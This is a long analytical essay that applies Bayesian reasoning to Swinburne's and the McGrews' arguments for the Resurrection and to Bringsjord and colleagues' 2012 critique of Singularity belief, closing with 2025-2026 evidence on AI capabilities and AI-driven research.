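- **That God would become incarnate (1/2).** Swinburne accepts that God may have several equally good things he could do, and the reviewer asks why the figure is not then 1/3 or less. Swinburne also gives 1/2 first to an incarnation of any kind and then to one particular kind, in which Jesus lacked full access to his divine knowledge. The narrower claim should have a lower probability unless the other kinds are impossible.
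- **That the evidence would be this good if he did (1/10).** Many people who knew only that God existed would not expect him to teach that he was God, atone for sins and rise from the dead.
- **That the evidence would be this good if he did not (1/1,000).** Swinburne defends this figure only briefly, and the reviewer objects that God already allows people to have evidence for beliefs that contradict Christianity.

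The 1/1,000 has a further weakness. On Swinburne's own figures, two-thirds of the probability of there being no incarnation comes from there being no God at all. In those cases he cannot argue that God would refuse to deceive people, so he has to rely on the coincidence alone. Suppose he reached 1/1,000 by multiplying a chance of 1/10 for the evidence about Jesus's life by an independent chance of 1/100 for the evidence of a miracle. But the same community preserved both, and people who already revered a prophet would be readier than others to believe that he had risen. If this raised the 1/100 to 1/20, the final result would be 87%, and if it raised it to 1/3, exactly 50%.

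The reviewer concludes that Swinburne has shown that a person can rationally hold credences that make the Resurrection very probable, but not that everyone ought to accept it. This seems right, because although the 97% follows from the inputs by Bayes' rule, the rule does not require anyone to start with those inputs.

### Dwindling probabilities

Alvin Plantinga, who is a Christian himself, thinks that historical arguments for Christianity are too weak to support firm belief. Plantinga (2000), in *Warranted Christian Belief*, objects to them with what he calls the principle of dwindling probabilities. He sets out the argument as a chain:

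1. God exists.
2. God would want to make some kind of revelation to humanity.
3. One could sensibly extend Jesus's teachings to the central Christian doctrines.
4. Jesus rose from the dead.
5. In raising him, God endorsed his teachings.
6. The extension of those teachings to the central doctrines is true.

Plantinga starts with a probability of 0.9 that God exists, estimates how probable each later claim is if all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities together. The McGrews give the product as just over 0.21. Swinburne gives it as 0.35 and words the last step a little differently. Either way, the conclusion is less probable than not, even with generous estimates at every step.

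In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, Swinburne answers that the product is only a minimum, because the doctrines could be true even if one of the intermediate claims were false. He adds that the probability need not fall much over a long chain of claims. If someone samples 90 of 100 widgets at random and finds them all red, it is reasonable to be 90% sure that all ten remaining widgets are red too. Each new red widget makes it more likely that the next one is red.

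Those points only slow the dwindling. More importantly, evidence for a later claim can also raise the probability of the earlier ones. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his sister went to Paris and a 20% chance that she went to Paris and visited the Louvre. She then sends him a photograph of herself in front of the *Mona Lisa*. He should now be nearly certain that she visited the Louvre, and therefore that she went to Paris. The longer claim is still no more probable than the shorter one, but it is now far more probable than the shorter one was before the photograph.

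The same thing happens in Swinburne's calculation. He starts with a 50% probability that God exists. The historical evidence raises this to about 98% if that evidence is equally improbable whether there is no God or a God who never became incarnate. His conclusion can therefore reach 97% without breaking any rule. The McGrews describe the Resurrection as a conduit, because testimony such as Peter's supports God's existence by supporting the Resurrection. If people already knew for certain that Jesus had risen, Peter's testimony would give them no further evidence about whether God exists.

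According to Reasonable Faith's *#691 Problem of Dwindling Probabilities*, Plantinga accepted Timothy McGrew's analysis and said he had objected only to the way Swinburne first formulated the argument. Thomas Crisp later tried to revive a similar argument. Lydia McGrew (2018) replied in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* that Crisp was trying to judge a concrete historical case without looking at its details.

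Plantinga's principle still applies to claims that the new evidence does not bear on. Testimony that Jesus was alive after his burial does little to show that later Christians interpreted his teaching correctly. If the Resurrection had a probability of 97%, and claims 5 and 6 in the chain each had a probability of 90% given everything before them, the probability that all three are true would be about 79%. Swinburne answers that most of the great Christian doctrines either follow from the incarnation and Resurrection or become very probable because of them.

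### The McGrews' cumulative case

Timothy and Lydia McGrew do not try to estimate the final probability of the Resurrection. They ask only how strongly the historical evidence favours it, which is a question about the Bayes factor. They assume that the Gospels and Acts are as trustworthy as other ancient histories on ordinary matters, and that the stories of Jesus's appearances record what the disciples really claimed. They then estimate a factor for each of three facts:

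| Evidence | Bayes factor in favour of the Resurrection |
|---|---|
| Women reported that the tomb was empty and that they had seen Jesus | 10² |
| Thirteen men said they had seen him and were willing to die for saying so | 10³⁹ |
| Paul, who had persecuted Christians, became one | 10³ |
| All three together | 10⁴⁴ |

A factor of 10⁴⁴ would raise a prior probability of one in 10⁴⁰ to more than 99.99%. Most of that factor comes from the testimony of the thirteen men. The McGrews give each man's testimony a factor of 1,000 and multiply these together to get 10³⁹.

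The McGrews justify the figure of 1,000 by considering the other explanations. They argue that the men had no obvious motive for a conspiracy, since they could expect persecution rather than wealth or power. Hallucinations would have had to include conversations and meals, be consistent for everyone present, and recur for more than a month before stopping. Kamikaze pilots and suicide bombers show that people will die for false beliefs, but the McGrews reply that those people died for a cause, not for a claim about what they had seen.

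*Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy* (2025) adds a mathematical model of the first of these explanations. It adapts David Grimes's method for assessing conspiracy theories to account for the number of witnesses and how long they kept to their story. A large group that keeps to a story for decades is less likely to be lying, because any member could have exposed the lie. But the model covers only whether the witnesses were sincere, so it doesn't rule out that they were mistaken.

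The McGrews' multiplication depends on the thirteen men being independent, but the men were friends who travelled and preached together. The McGrews quote the logician John Venn, who warned that one can seldom rule out collusion or calculate its effect, and the statistician William Kruskal, who advised, "Do not multiply lightly." They agree that the independence assumption almost certainly fails, but argue that its failure makes their case stronger.

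The McGrews are right that dependence can count for or against the Resurrection, depending on whether the testimonies fit together better if it happened or if it did not. They reason that news of one disciple dying for his testimony would have frightened the others, but liars more than men who knew they were telling the truth. Similarly, men who had really seen Jesus could encourage one another to stand firm, whereas a man who had seen nothing, or only something vague, would probably have given way.

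This is a reasonable argument against a conspiracy, but it cannot support a factor as large as 10³⁹. As with the copied reports, a single cause that would lead all thirteen men to testify limits the factor, no matter how many men there were. The McGrews themselves discuss one such cause, in which God sent the disciples visions exactly like meetings with a living man while Jesus's body stayed dead. By definition, these visions would explain the testimony as well as the Resurrection does. The McGrews put the probability of such visions, if Jesus did not rise, at less than one in a thousand. A factor of 10³⁹ would require that probability to be less than about one in 10³⁹, and their objection that a truthful God would have no reason to send such visions does not justify nearly that much confidence. If the probability were one in a billion, the thirteen men together could contribute a factor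 of at most a billion.

Another limit is that the McGrews' calculation assumes the texts are right about what the thirteen men claimed. Nobody today can question the men, so people have to rely on the documents, and the McGrews acknowledge that their calculation would show little if the documents were wrong. In *Response Bayes, Skeptics, and the Resurrection*, a critic objects that defenders of such arguments first use evidence to show that the Gospel writers were reliable, then treat that reliability as fixed when the writers report something extraordinary. A report of a miracle should also make a reader less confident in the writer. If there is even a one in a thousand chance that such stories would have developed without a resurrection, the documents can favour the Resurrection by a factor of at most 1,000.

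In an addendum of September 2025, the McGrews withdrew one of their supports for the assumption, Gary Habermas's survey of scholars. They had relied on it to claim wide agreement that the disciples at least gave the testimony that Christians have traditionally attributed to them. They now doubt that most liberal and sceptical scholars would grant this. They say their argument does not crucially depend on the survey, because they have since published their own evidence that the Gospels are reliable.

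### The same evidence from different starting points

Swinburne's figures give the historical evidence a Bayes factor of 100 (1/10 divided by 1/1,000), almost the same as the factor of 99 for one report from a witness who is right 99% of the time. He reaches 97% because he starts from 25%. A person who started from one in a million would end at about 0.01%.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting point and on whether the witnesses are independent. The McGrews' estimates would give a factor of 10⁸ if the thirteen men counted as a single witness.

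| Prior probability | After a factor of 100 | After a factor of 10⁸ | After a factor of 10⁴⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | Almost 0% | 0.01% | Almost 100% |

Everyone represented in the table could agree that the Resurrection is weighty and unseen. That agreement would not settle which row or column to choose, because the definition leaves out how probable a proposition was before the evidence came in and whether the evidence comes from separate sources. The imagined asteroid impact of 2040 is also weighty and unseen, but astronomers know roughly how often such impacts happen, and observatories on different continents can measure the asteroid's path independently.

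## The 2012 case against belief in the Singularity

Nobody has witnessed the Singularity, so there is no testimony to weigh. People who expect it rely on arguments about what would cause it. Bringsjord and colleagues take the argument they consider most important and try to show that its premises reach none of the four positive levels on their version of Chisholm's scale.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's three premises

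I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

In 2010 Chalmers broke this reasoning into steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

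| Premise | Chalmers's main support |
|---|---|
| There will be AI | People will be able to simulate a brain, and evolution has already produced intelligence without a designer |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | The methods that produce AI will probably be ones that people can improve |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | More intelligent designers can design correspondingly more intelligent machines |

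If all three are true, there will be AI++. To support the first, Chalmers relies mostly on brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to approximate a brain's behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a successful emulation would be an AI. He measures intelligence here by behaviour alone, so the emulation need not be conscious.

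The third premise, which contains Good's idea, requires each machine to improve on the last by at least some minimum amount. If the first machine gained 10 points of intelligence over its designer, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain would never exceed 20 points. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection in one of 26 commentaries on the article. Chalmers replied that he had defined the steps to have a minimum size. That keeps the argument valid, but someone still has to show that real machines would keep making steps that large. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticizes the argument on this point, contending that its assumptions about growth lack support. Bringsjord and colleagues hardly discuss this weakness and aim nearly all their criticism at the first premise.

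The 2012 version also leaves out two of Chalmers's qualifications. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, and he adds "absent defeaters" to all three, where a defeater might be a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. The 2012 premises have no dates, so they don't show that the Singularity will happen by 2112, yet the paper equates their conclusion with the Singularity proposition, which has a deadline of a century.

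Chalmers is the 2012 paper's main example of a believer, but he could consistently have thought the Singularity proposition improbable. He put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and the proposition also requires two further steps by 2112 and no defeaters. In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers allows until the end of this century to simulate brain cells and their connections, another century for the brain's remaining structure, and a third for a body and surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". On that cautious schedule, even the first premise would come true long after 2112.

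### A machine with infinite time

Bringsjord and colleagues use the mathematics of computation to show that the first premise is not certain. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. Given enough time, it can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. But Turing proved that no such machine can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. A machine can run the program and report if it stops. If the program is still running after a billion steps, however, the machine may be unable to determine whether it will stop later.

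An infinite-time Turing machine, which the mathematicians Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis analysed in 2000, can complete infinitely many steps and then continue. It can therefore determine whether a program ever stops. It writes a 0, runs the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. After infinitely many steps, it reads the digit, which is still 0 only if the program never stops.

Bringsjord and colleagues then make three suppositions:

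1. Human minds process information in ways that go beyond any Turing machine, perhaps as infinite-time machines do.
2. AI can do only what a Turing machine can.
3. The process of creating AI is also limited to what a Turing machine can do.

If all three suppositions were true, AI could never compute everything a human mind can, and in that sense could never match it. The suppositions do not contradict one another, so it is consistent to deny the first premise, that there will be human-level AI. That premise therefore does not follow from the axioms of logic and mathematics, and the paper concludes that it is not certain.

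The paper is right that the premise is not certain, but this establishes very little. A much simpler story would also show that the premise is not a logical truth. An asteroid might kill everyone tomorrow, and no axiom of mathematics rules that out. Almost no claim about the future is a logical truth, including the claim that the Sun will rise. It also doesn't follow that a claim is uncertain because it is not a logical truth. "I exist" does not follow from the axioms of set theory either, yet the paper gives it as an example of certainty.

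### Whether the doubt is reasonable

Bringsjord and colleagues say the same reasoning also shows that the premise is open to reasonable doubt. This is a much stronger claim, because a story can be consistent without being a good reason for doubt. A defendant might have an unknown identical twin, but a juror needs some evidence of a twin before the possibility should affect the verdict.

The 2012 paper argues that reasonable doubt remains about whether human minds stay within Turing's limit. In support, it cites two earlier works that Selmer Bringsjord co-wrote, including a book on hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond what a Turing machine can do. In another paper, *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord complains that researchers can no longer be content to say that intelligence consists in processing information. His demand for precision is fair, since different kinds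 of machine process information in different ways, but it does not show which kind a brain is.

In his reply in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Michael Anissimov asks what basis there is for thinking that people can do more than a Turing machine. He argues that decades of cognitive science, and a preference for simpler explanations, suggest that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine doing many things in parallel. He also cites the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. If intelligence is a collection of algorithms, a Turing machine can be intelligent.

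The second argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that intelligence is only a collection of algorithms, which anyone who believes in hypercomputing minds will deny. Anissimov says this assumption has broad support in the field but acknowledges that not everyone accepts it. He also suspects that his opponents start from an intuition that humans are special and then look for arguments to support it, as people once did to separate humans from animals. He may be right about their motive, but motives are no better as evidence here than they were against people who hope for immortality.

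His first argument is enough. A brain has a finite number of neurons, each of which fires at most a few hundred times a second, and nobody has observed one completing an infinite number of steps. A mathematical argument could still show that the mind does something no algorithm can. But Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book in which Bringsjord was to take the opposite side, points out that no such argument has won general acceptance. By contrast, Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop is generally accepted.

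Someone who takes hypercomputation more seriously still has to consider the other suppositions. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that human minds exceed Turing's limit. If they do, she gives a 50% chance that engineers could never build a machine that also exceeds it. If engineers could not, she gives a 50% chance that their machines would fall short of human intelligence in practice. The chance that all three are true is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is a small but real reason for doubt.

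Other doubts were much larger in 2012. Nobody knew how to build a human-level AI, and research might have stalled or governments might have stopped it. So Bringsjord and colleagues were right that the premise was not beyond reasonable doubt, but Chalmers had not claimed that it was. His credence was somewhere over one-half.

### The companion paper

Selmer Bringsjord makes a stronger claim in "Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle", his own commentary on the 2010 article. As Chalmers summarises it, the main argument is that a system at the level of a Turing machine can never create one above that level. A series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can therefore never reach AI++, so at least one of the premises must be false. A secondary argument places humans above Turing's limit and AI below it, so AI can never reach the human level. The chapter's argument required only that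 hypercomputation be possible.

Chalmers gives four objections:

- **Intelligence is not the same as computational class.** A mouse, an ape, an ordinary person and Einstein may all be at the level of a Turing machine. There is then plenty of room for machines far more intelligent than Einstein at the same level.
- **A machine can use the world outside it.** The theorem covers only what a computer can create with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an AI might assemble a device that uses them.
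- **There is little reason to place humans above the limit.** Bringsjord has argued for this elsewhere from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof, but Chalmers thinks such arguments fail.
- **If humans are above it, AI could be too.** Whatever natural process gives people this power, engineers might be able to build it into a machine.

The first objection alone defeats the main argument. Bringsjord would have to show that superintelligence requires hypercomputation, and nothing in the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" suggests that it does. The fourth also weakens the chapter's argument. Chalmers had already pointed out in his original article that his premises do not require an AI to be a computer in the usual sense. Even if brains rely on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, as the physicist Roger Penrose thinks, people might build machines that rely on them too.

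### Toddlers and programs in 2012

A proposition can also be evident, mainly through perception, so Bringsjord and colleagues ask what anyone could see in 2012 that suggested human-level AI was on its way, and they answer that there was nothing. They write that a sharp toddler could still "make a mockery" of any machine that tried to hold a conversation. They add that no computer could take the mathematical specification of a function on the natural numbers and write a program to compute it, even for the simple functions taught in beginners' programming classes, though this task ought to suit machines.

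An example might be the function that gives the smallest prime number larger than n. A beginner can write a program that tries n + 1, n + 2 and so on, checking each for factors. The authors ask for a machine that can handle an arbitrary function, which is too much if they mean it literally, because a specification can describe a function that no program computes. One such function gives 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it does not. But their complaint about the simple cases is still valid as a report of what they saw.

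Vinge was not convinced even of that, and replied that the task sounded feasible with the computers and software of 2012, at least at a level competitive with people. The same book also contains evidence of steady progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, reports in his chapter that his laboratory's neural networks had won seven international pattern-recognition contests since 2009. In a 2011 contest to identify traffic signs, one of them misidentified 0.56% of the signs, while people averaged 1.16%. Recognising signs is far easier than holding a conversation, so this does not refute the remark about toddlers.

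Machines have since learned to converse and to write programs from descriptions, so both observations are now evidence only about 2012. Even then they were weak evidence against the Singularity proposition, because human-level AI could arrive in 2090 without any sign of it in 2012. Suppose that, before looking at the state of the technology, someone had a credence of 0.1 that human-level AI would arrive within 15 years, 0.5 that it would arrive later in the century, and 0.4 that it would not arrive in the century. Suppose too that machines as poor as those of 2012 were half as likely if AI was less than 15 years away as in either other case. Halving the 0.1 to 0.05 and renormalizing lowers the credence in AI within the century from 60% to 0.55 / 0.95, or 58%.

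Chalmers makes the same point to another sceptic, Igor Aleksander. The distance between existing machines and human-level AI can cast doubt on forecasts that such AI will arrive within years, and perhaps within decades, but hardly on a forecast that it will arrive within centuries.

### Whether the premises were probable

This leaves weak rationalism, which requires only that each premise be probable. Bringsjord and colleagues do not think the premises were probable. Following the philosopher Clark Glymour, they date AI from Aristotle's work on logic more than two thousand years ago. They say that no machine could yet solve programming problems as well as a mediocre novice, despite all that time and hardware that moves information far faster than a brain does. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument".

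One problem is the starting date. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to estimate the chance of a first success from a record of failures. It treats every possible yearly success rate as equally likely at the outset. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is then

m / (n + m + 1)

If we count about 2,350 years from Aristotle to 2012, the chance of building an AI in the century after 2012 is 100/2,451, or 4%. If we count 56 years from the 1956 conference that gave AI its name, the chance is 100/157, or 64%. Neither figure is very reliable, but the later starting date is more sensible because nobody could have built an AI before there were computers.

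Bringsjord and colleagues also make a more philosophical argument against believers' claim to know that machines more intelligent than humans will probably arrive. To know this, they argue, believers would have to know what the difference in intelligence consists of. Bringsjord and colleagues searched believers' writings and found no account of it, so they conclude that believers are not entitled to the claim.

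The first step is doubtful, since people can often tell that two things differ without knowing what the difference is. A father can know that his daughter plays the piano better than he does without being able to say what musical talent is. Doctors knew that some diseases were more contagious than others before they knew about germs. Believers do need some way to recognise a machine more intelligent than a human, or no one can test their forecast, but the first step requires more than that.

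They also accept as an answer only a difference between the functions that humans can compute and those that the machines can compute. But a person with unlimited time and paper can follow any computer program by hand, and so can compute everything a Turing machine can. By this standard, no ordinary computer could be more intelligent than a human, and Einstein was no more intelligent than anyone else who could follow instructions. Chalmers found the same mistake in the companion paper.

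### Speed and weak superhumanity

Bringsjord and colleagues consider the reply that superhuman machines would play better chess, solve harder logical problems or score higher on intelligence tests. They dismiss it because such machines might only be faster. Programmers have long known that a machine could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation of the game. Bringsjord and colleagues write that nobody would be very impressed if aliens arrived with hardware fast enough to do this.

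The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. A computer that checked a trillion trillion of them every second would need about 10⁹⁶ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. If aliens could check every game, governments would have good reason to find out what else they could do.

In a footnote, Bringsjord and colleagues concede that machines able to search everyone's email might one day prevent crimes before they happen. They think this may even be likely, but say it would involve "no fundamentally new functionality". Perhaps so, but such machines would still change what rational people write in their emails. Whether a machine is weighty depends on what it does, not on whether we call it intelligent. Chalmers similarly remarks that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they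 were truly intelligent.

Vinge answers the demand for an account more directly. He agrees that running the software of 2012 very fast would not make it superhuman. He asks readers to imagine a machine that passes a demanding version of Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If that machine ran much faster, it would have what he calls "weak superhumanity". At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's worth of human thinking in under nine hours.

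Selmer Bringsjord accepted in 1992 that a machine would one day pass the Turing test, though he gave no date. If he was right and computers keep getting faster, he should expect weak superhumanity too. He could still deny that it is really superhuman, or that passing the test takes human intelligence. Vinge calls it weak because he expects superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed, and in his 1993 essay he doubted that a dog's mind would reach human insights however fast it ran. Chalmers also excludes mere speed from his definition of AI+. Weak superhumanity is therefore a clear example of how a machine could outperform people, but it does not establish Chalmers's second premise.

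Greater speed could also lead to greater intelligence. Chalmers describes human-level machines that need two years of their own working time to design each new processor, which is twice as fast as the last. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, and the next takes six months. These times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings. Physical limits would stop the process well before that. But if each generation were also 10% more intelligent, the machines could become far more intelligent than their first designers within a few years.

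### A measure of intelligence

When Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that nobody had specified the difference between human and superhuman intelligence, a mathematical account had been in print for five years. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They defined the intelligence Υ of an agent π as

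Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ that gives rewards within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 32 times the weight of one that takes 15.

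An agent that learns to do fairly well in most environments scores higher than one that plays noughts and crosses perfectly but fails at everything else, even though both may be ordinary programs. In these terms, AI+ is a machine with a higher score than any human. The definition also comes close to meeting the paper's requirement, because an agent is a function from what it has observed so far to what it does next. Two agents with different scores must therefore be different functions, though both may be within Turing's limit.

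The measure has serious drawbacks. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an exact score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, and changing the language can alter the ranking of two agents. A person could reasonably reject the definition for these reasons, but could not reasonably say that believers had none. The measure meets the demand for a definition but doesn't make the Singularity any more probable, because it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build a machine with a superhuman score.

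### Vinge on planning by scenarios

Vinge accepts that the Singularity is weighty, unseen and distant in time, but he does not think this counts against taking it seriously. He finds it weighty even if it never happens, because progress towards it has already made old questions about identity, consciousness and death more pressing. He is not surprised that superintelligence is unseen, and he complains that people call a milestone trivial only after a machine has passed it. He expects that distance to shrink gradually, as machines do more of what only people could do and as people working with computers become more powerful.

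Ideally, he writes, scientists would combine reasoning with experiments that quickly disprove as many ideas as possible. They can seldom do this with forecasts of technology, so he recommends that planners imagine several scenarios, decide which signs would point towards each, and revise their plans as the signs appear. The shopkeeper could do the same with a river gauge, buying sandbags now and booking the warehouse only if the water passes a level that has usually preceded a flood.

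This is good advice, and it doesn't require belief in a particular scenario. Vinge defends a way of acting, which Bringsjord and colleagues did not attack. But planners still need rough probabilities, because anyone can invent more scenarios than there is money to prepare for. They also need to decide in advance which signs to look for, or they may dismiss each one after it appears.

Vinge also sees some value in fideism. He thinks entrepreneurs with no faith in their projects would fail less often, but the world would lose or postpone many wonderful inventions. That can be true even if most entrepreneurs are wrong about their own projects. Suppose ten founders each believe their company will succeed, and each has a 15% chance. An investor who knows the odds may still fund all ten if one success would pay for the failures. The founders' faith is useful to her, but it is not evidence that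 any particular company will succeed. The arrangement is less attractive if a failed project harms people who never agreed to the risk.

### Arguments the authors did not test

The charge of fideism holds only if every argument for a proposition fails, but Bringsjord and colleagues examine only the one they consider dominant. They do not discuss Chalmers's emulation argument, his main reason for accepting the premise they attack most. They also do not test the inductive arguments, although Kurzweil's case seems to rest mostly on generalising from past trends, as Eric Steinhart (2012) notes.

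Some of those arguments are poor. In his chapter of the same book, Schmidhuber lists major events in history, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the World Wide Web, at intervals that keep halving and converge on about 2040. He warns that he may have chosen events to suit himself, since he was born in 1963 and would like to see the Singularity. A historian in 1525 could have made a similar list from the printing press in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If those intervals had kept halving, they would have converged on 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people may simply remember recent events in more detail, which would make history seem to accelerate in any age.

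Examining the other arguments in this way might have shown that none was any good. The chapter does not do this, so it supports a narrower conclusion. In 2012 nobody had proved that the Singularity would come within a century or perceived it coming, and anyone nearly certain of it had gone beyond the evidence. Someone with a credence of 0.3, or even 0.6, may have weighed the same evidence sensibly.

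The 2012 paper says its conclusion "in no way implies" that the Singularity proposition is false. It compares believers in the Singularity to friends who hold religious beliefs without argument or perception, and says that only a disproof would justify calling those beliefs falsehoods.

The verdict also does not settle how much attention the possibility deserves. In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers argues that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment.

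## Forecasts of transformative AI on the evidence of 2025 and 2026

In 2012, people who expected the Singularity had very little to observe and argued mostly about its causes. Engineers have since built machines that can do what Bringsjord and colleagues said no machine could, and economists have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. This evidence has different implications for transformative AI and for superintelligence (machines vastly more intelligent than humans).

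### What is still unseen

Transformative AI is weighty because people who knew that a change as large as the industrial revolution was coming would have reason to choose different careers, investments and laws. But nobody has observed an effect on that scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

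Transformative AI is therefore still unseen under the broader 2011 wording, which covers events. It is less clear whether transformative AI is unseen under the 2012 wording, which requires invisible beings. Today's systems might transform an economy if they became cheaper and more reliable. In that case, the machines are already on sale and only their effect is unseen. Superintelligence is unseen under either wording, because although some programs far surpass people at chess, no machine vastly surpasses them in general intelligence.

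Forecasters now disagree about whether superintelligence and the Singularity are distant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60% chance of an AI system building its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028. Anyone who agrees with him expects a major step towards superintelligence soon. Calling the Singularity distant now implies a view about the forecasts, whereas in 2012 people could do so without saying how probable it was.

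### The first premise since 2012

Chalmers's first premise is that there will be human-level AI. Bringsjord and colleagues argued against it on the grounds that toddlers were better than machines at conversation and that machines failed at beginners' programming exercises. Anyone can now get a chatbot to write a working program that finds the smallest prime larger than n. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026.

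Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023; 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025; and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

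All these measures have limits. An employee who failed half of their two-day assignments would need a lot of supervision. METR also says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Some tests contain mistakes, and Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. It found that at least 59% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, which makes models look worse than they are. It also found that models had seen some of the test's problems during training, which makes them look better than they are.

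Even so, the results should change the mind of anyone who accepted the 2012 argument. Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote in 2011 that the toddler's superiority at conversation counted against the Singularity proposition, so machines' success at conversation has to count in its favor. Suppose a woman in 2012 was 60% confident that human-level AI would arrive within the century, and thought machines were three times as likely to converse and program by 2026 if it was going to arrive as if it was not. Her odds should have risen from 3:2 to 9:2, which is a credence of about 82%.

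She should not multiply by three again for mathematics and again for long tasks. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, produced nearly all these results, so the results are not independent evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people on optimisation problems in AI research, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, though the same models often fail at complex debugging. The optimisation results weaken the sceptical view that such models only imitate people. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance, which is too strong as a general rule. The first premise now looks probable, but it is not yet evident because nobody has observed a machine that can match an average person across the whole range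 of mental work.

### AI that does AI research

The other two premises say that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to superintelligence. Both are more plausible if machines can do AI research, and AI companies have published several figures on this:

- Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.
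- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of what the median researcher there spends on coding agents, which are models that write and edit code on their own. The figure was close to zero in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra.
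- Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

These figures show that researchers use AI far more than they used to, but not how much more they discover. A 100-fold increase could be a rise from 0.01% to 1%. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be writing longer programs, or programs nobody would have bothered to write before.

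Estimates of productivity are more relevant. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four. Cunningham and colleagues find the exact sizes hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear. But people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the trial is better evidence about self-assessment than about current models.

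METR has also tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. METR let six models try, with up to $10,000 to spend, enough for about a 4% improvement at the human rate. The models made only small contributions. The test was hard because they started from the March 2026 record, and people had already found the easier improvements by then.

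Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress. Its engineers could still be four times as productive. Suppose researchers spend half of a project writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the original time, so research goes only 1.6 times as fast.

### How strong the feedback is

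I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because discoveries may become harder as research advances or because something that AI can't speed up may hold the research back. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as depending on whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, outweighs diminishing returns.

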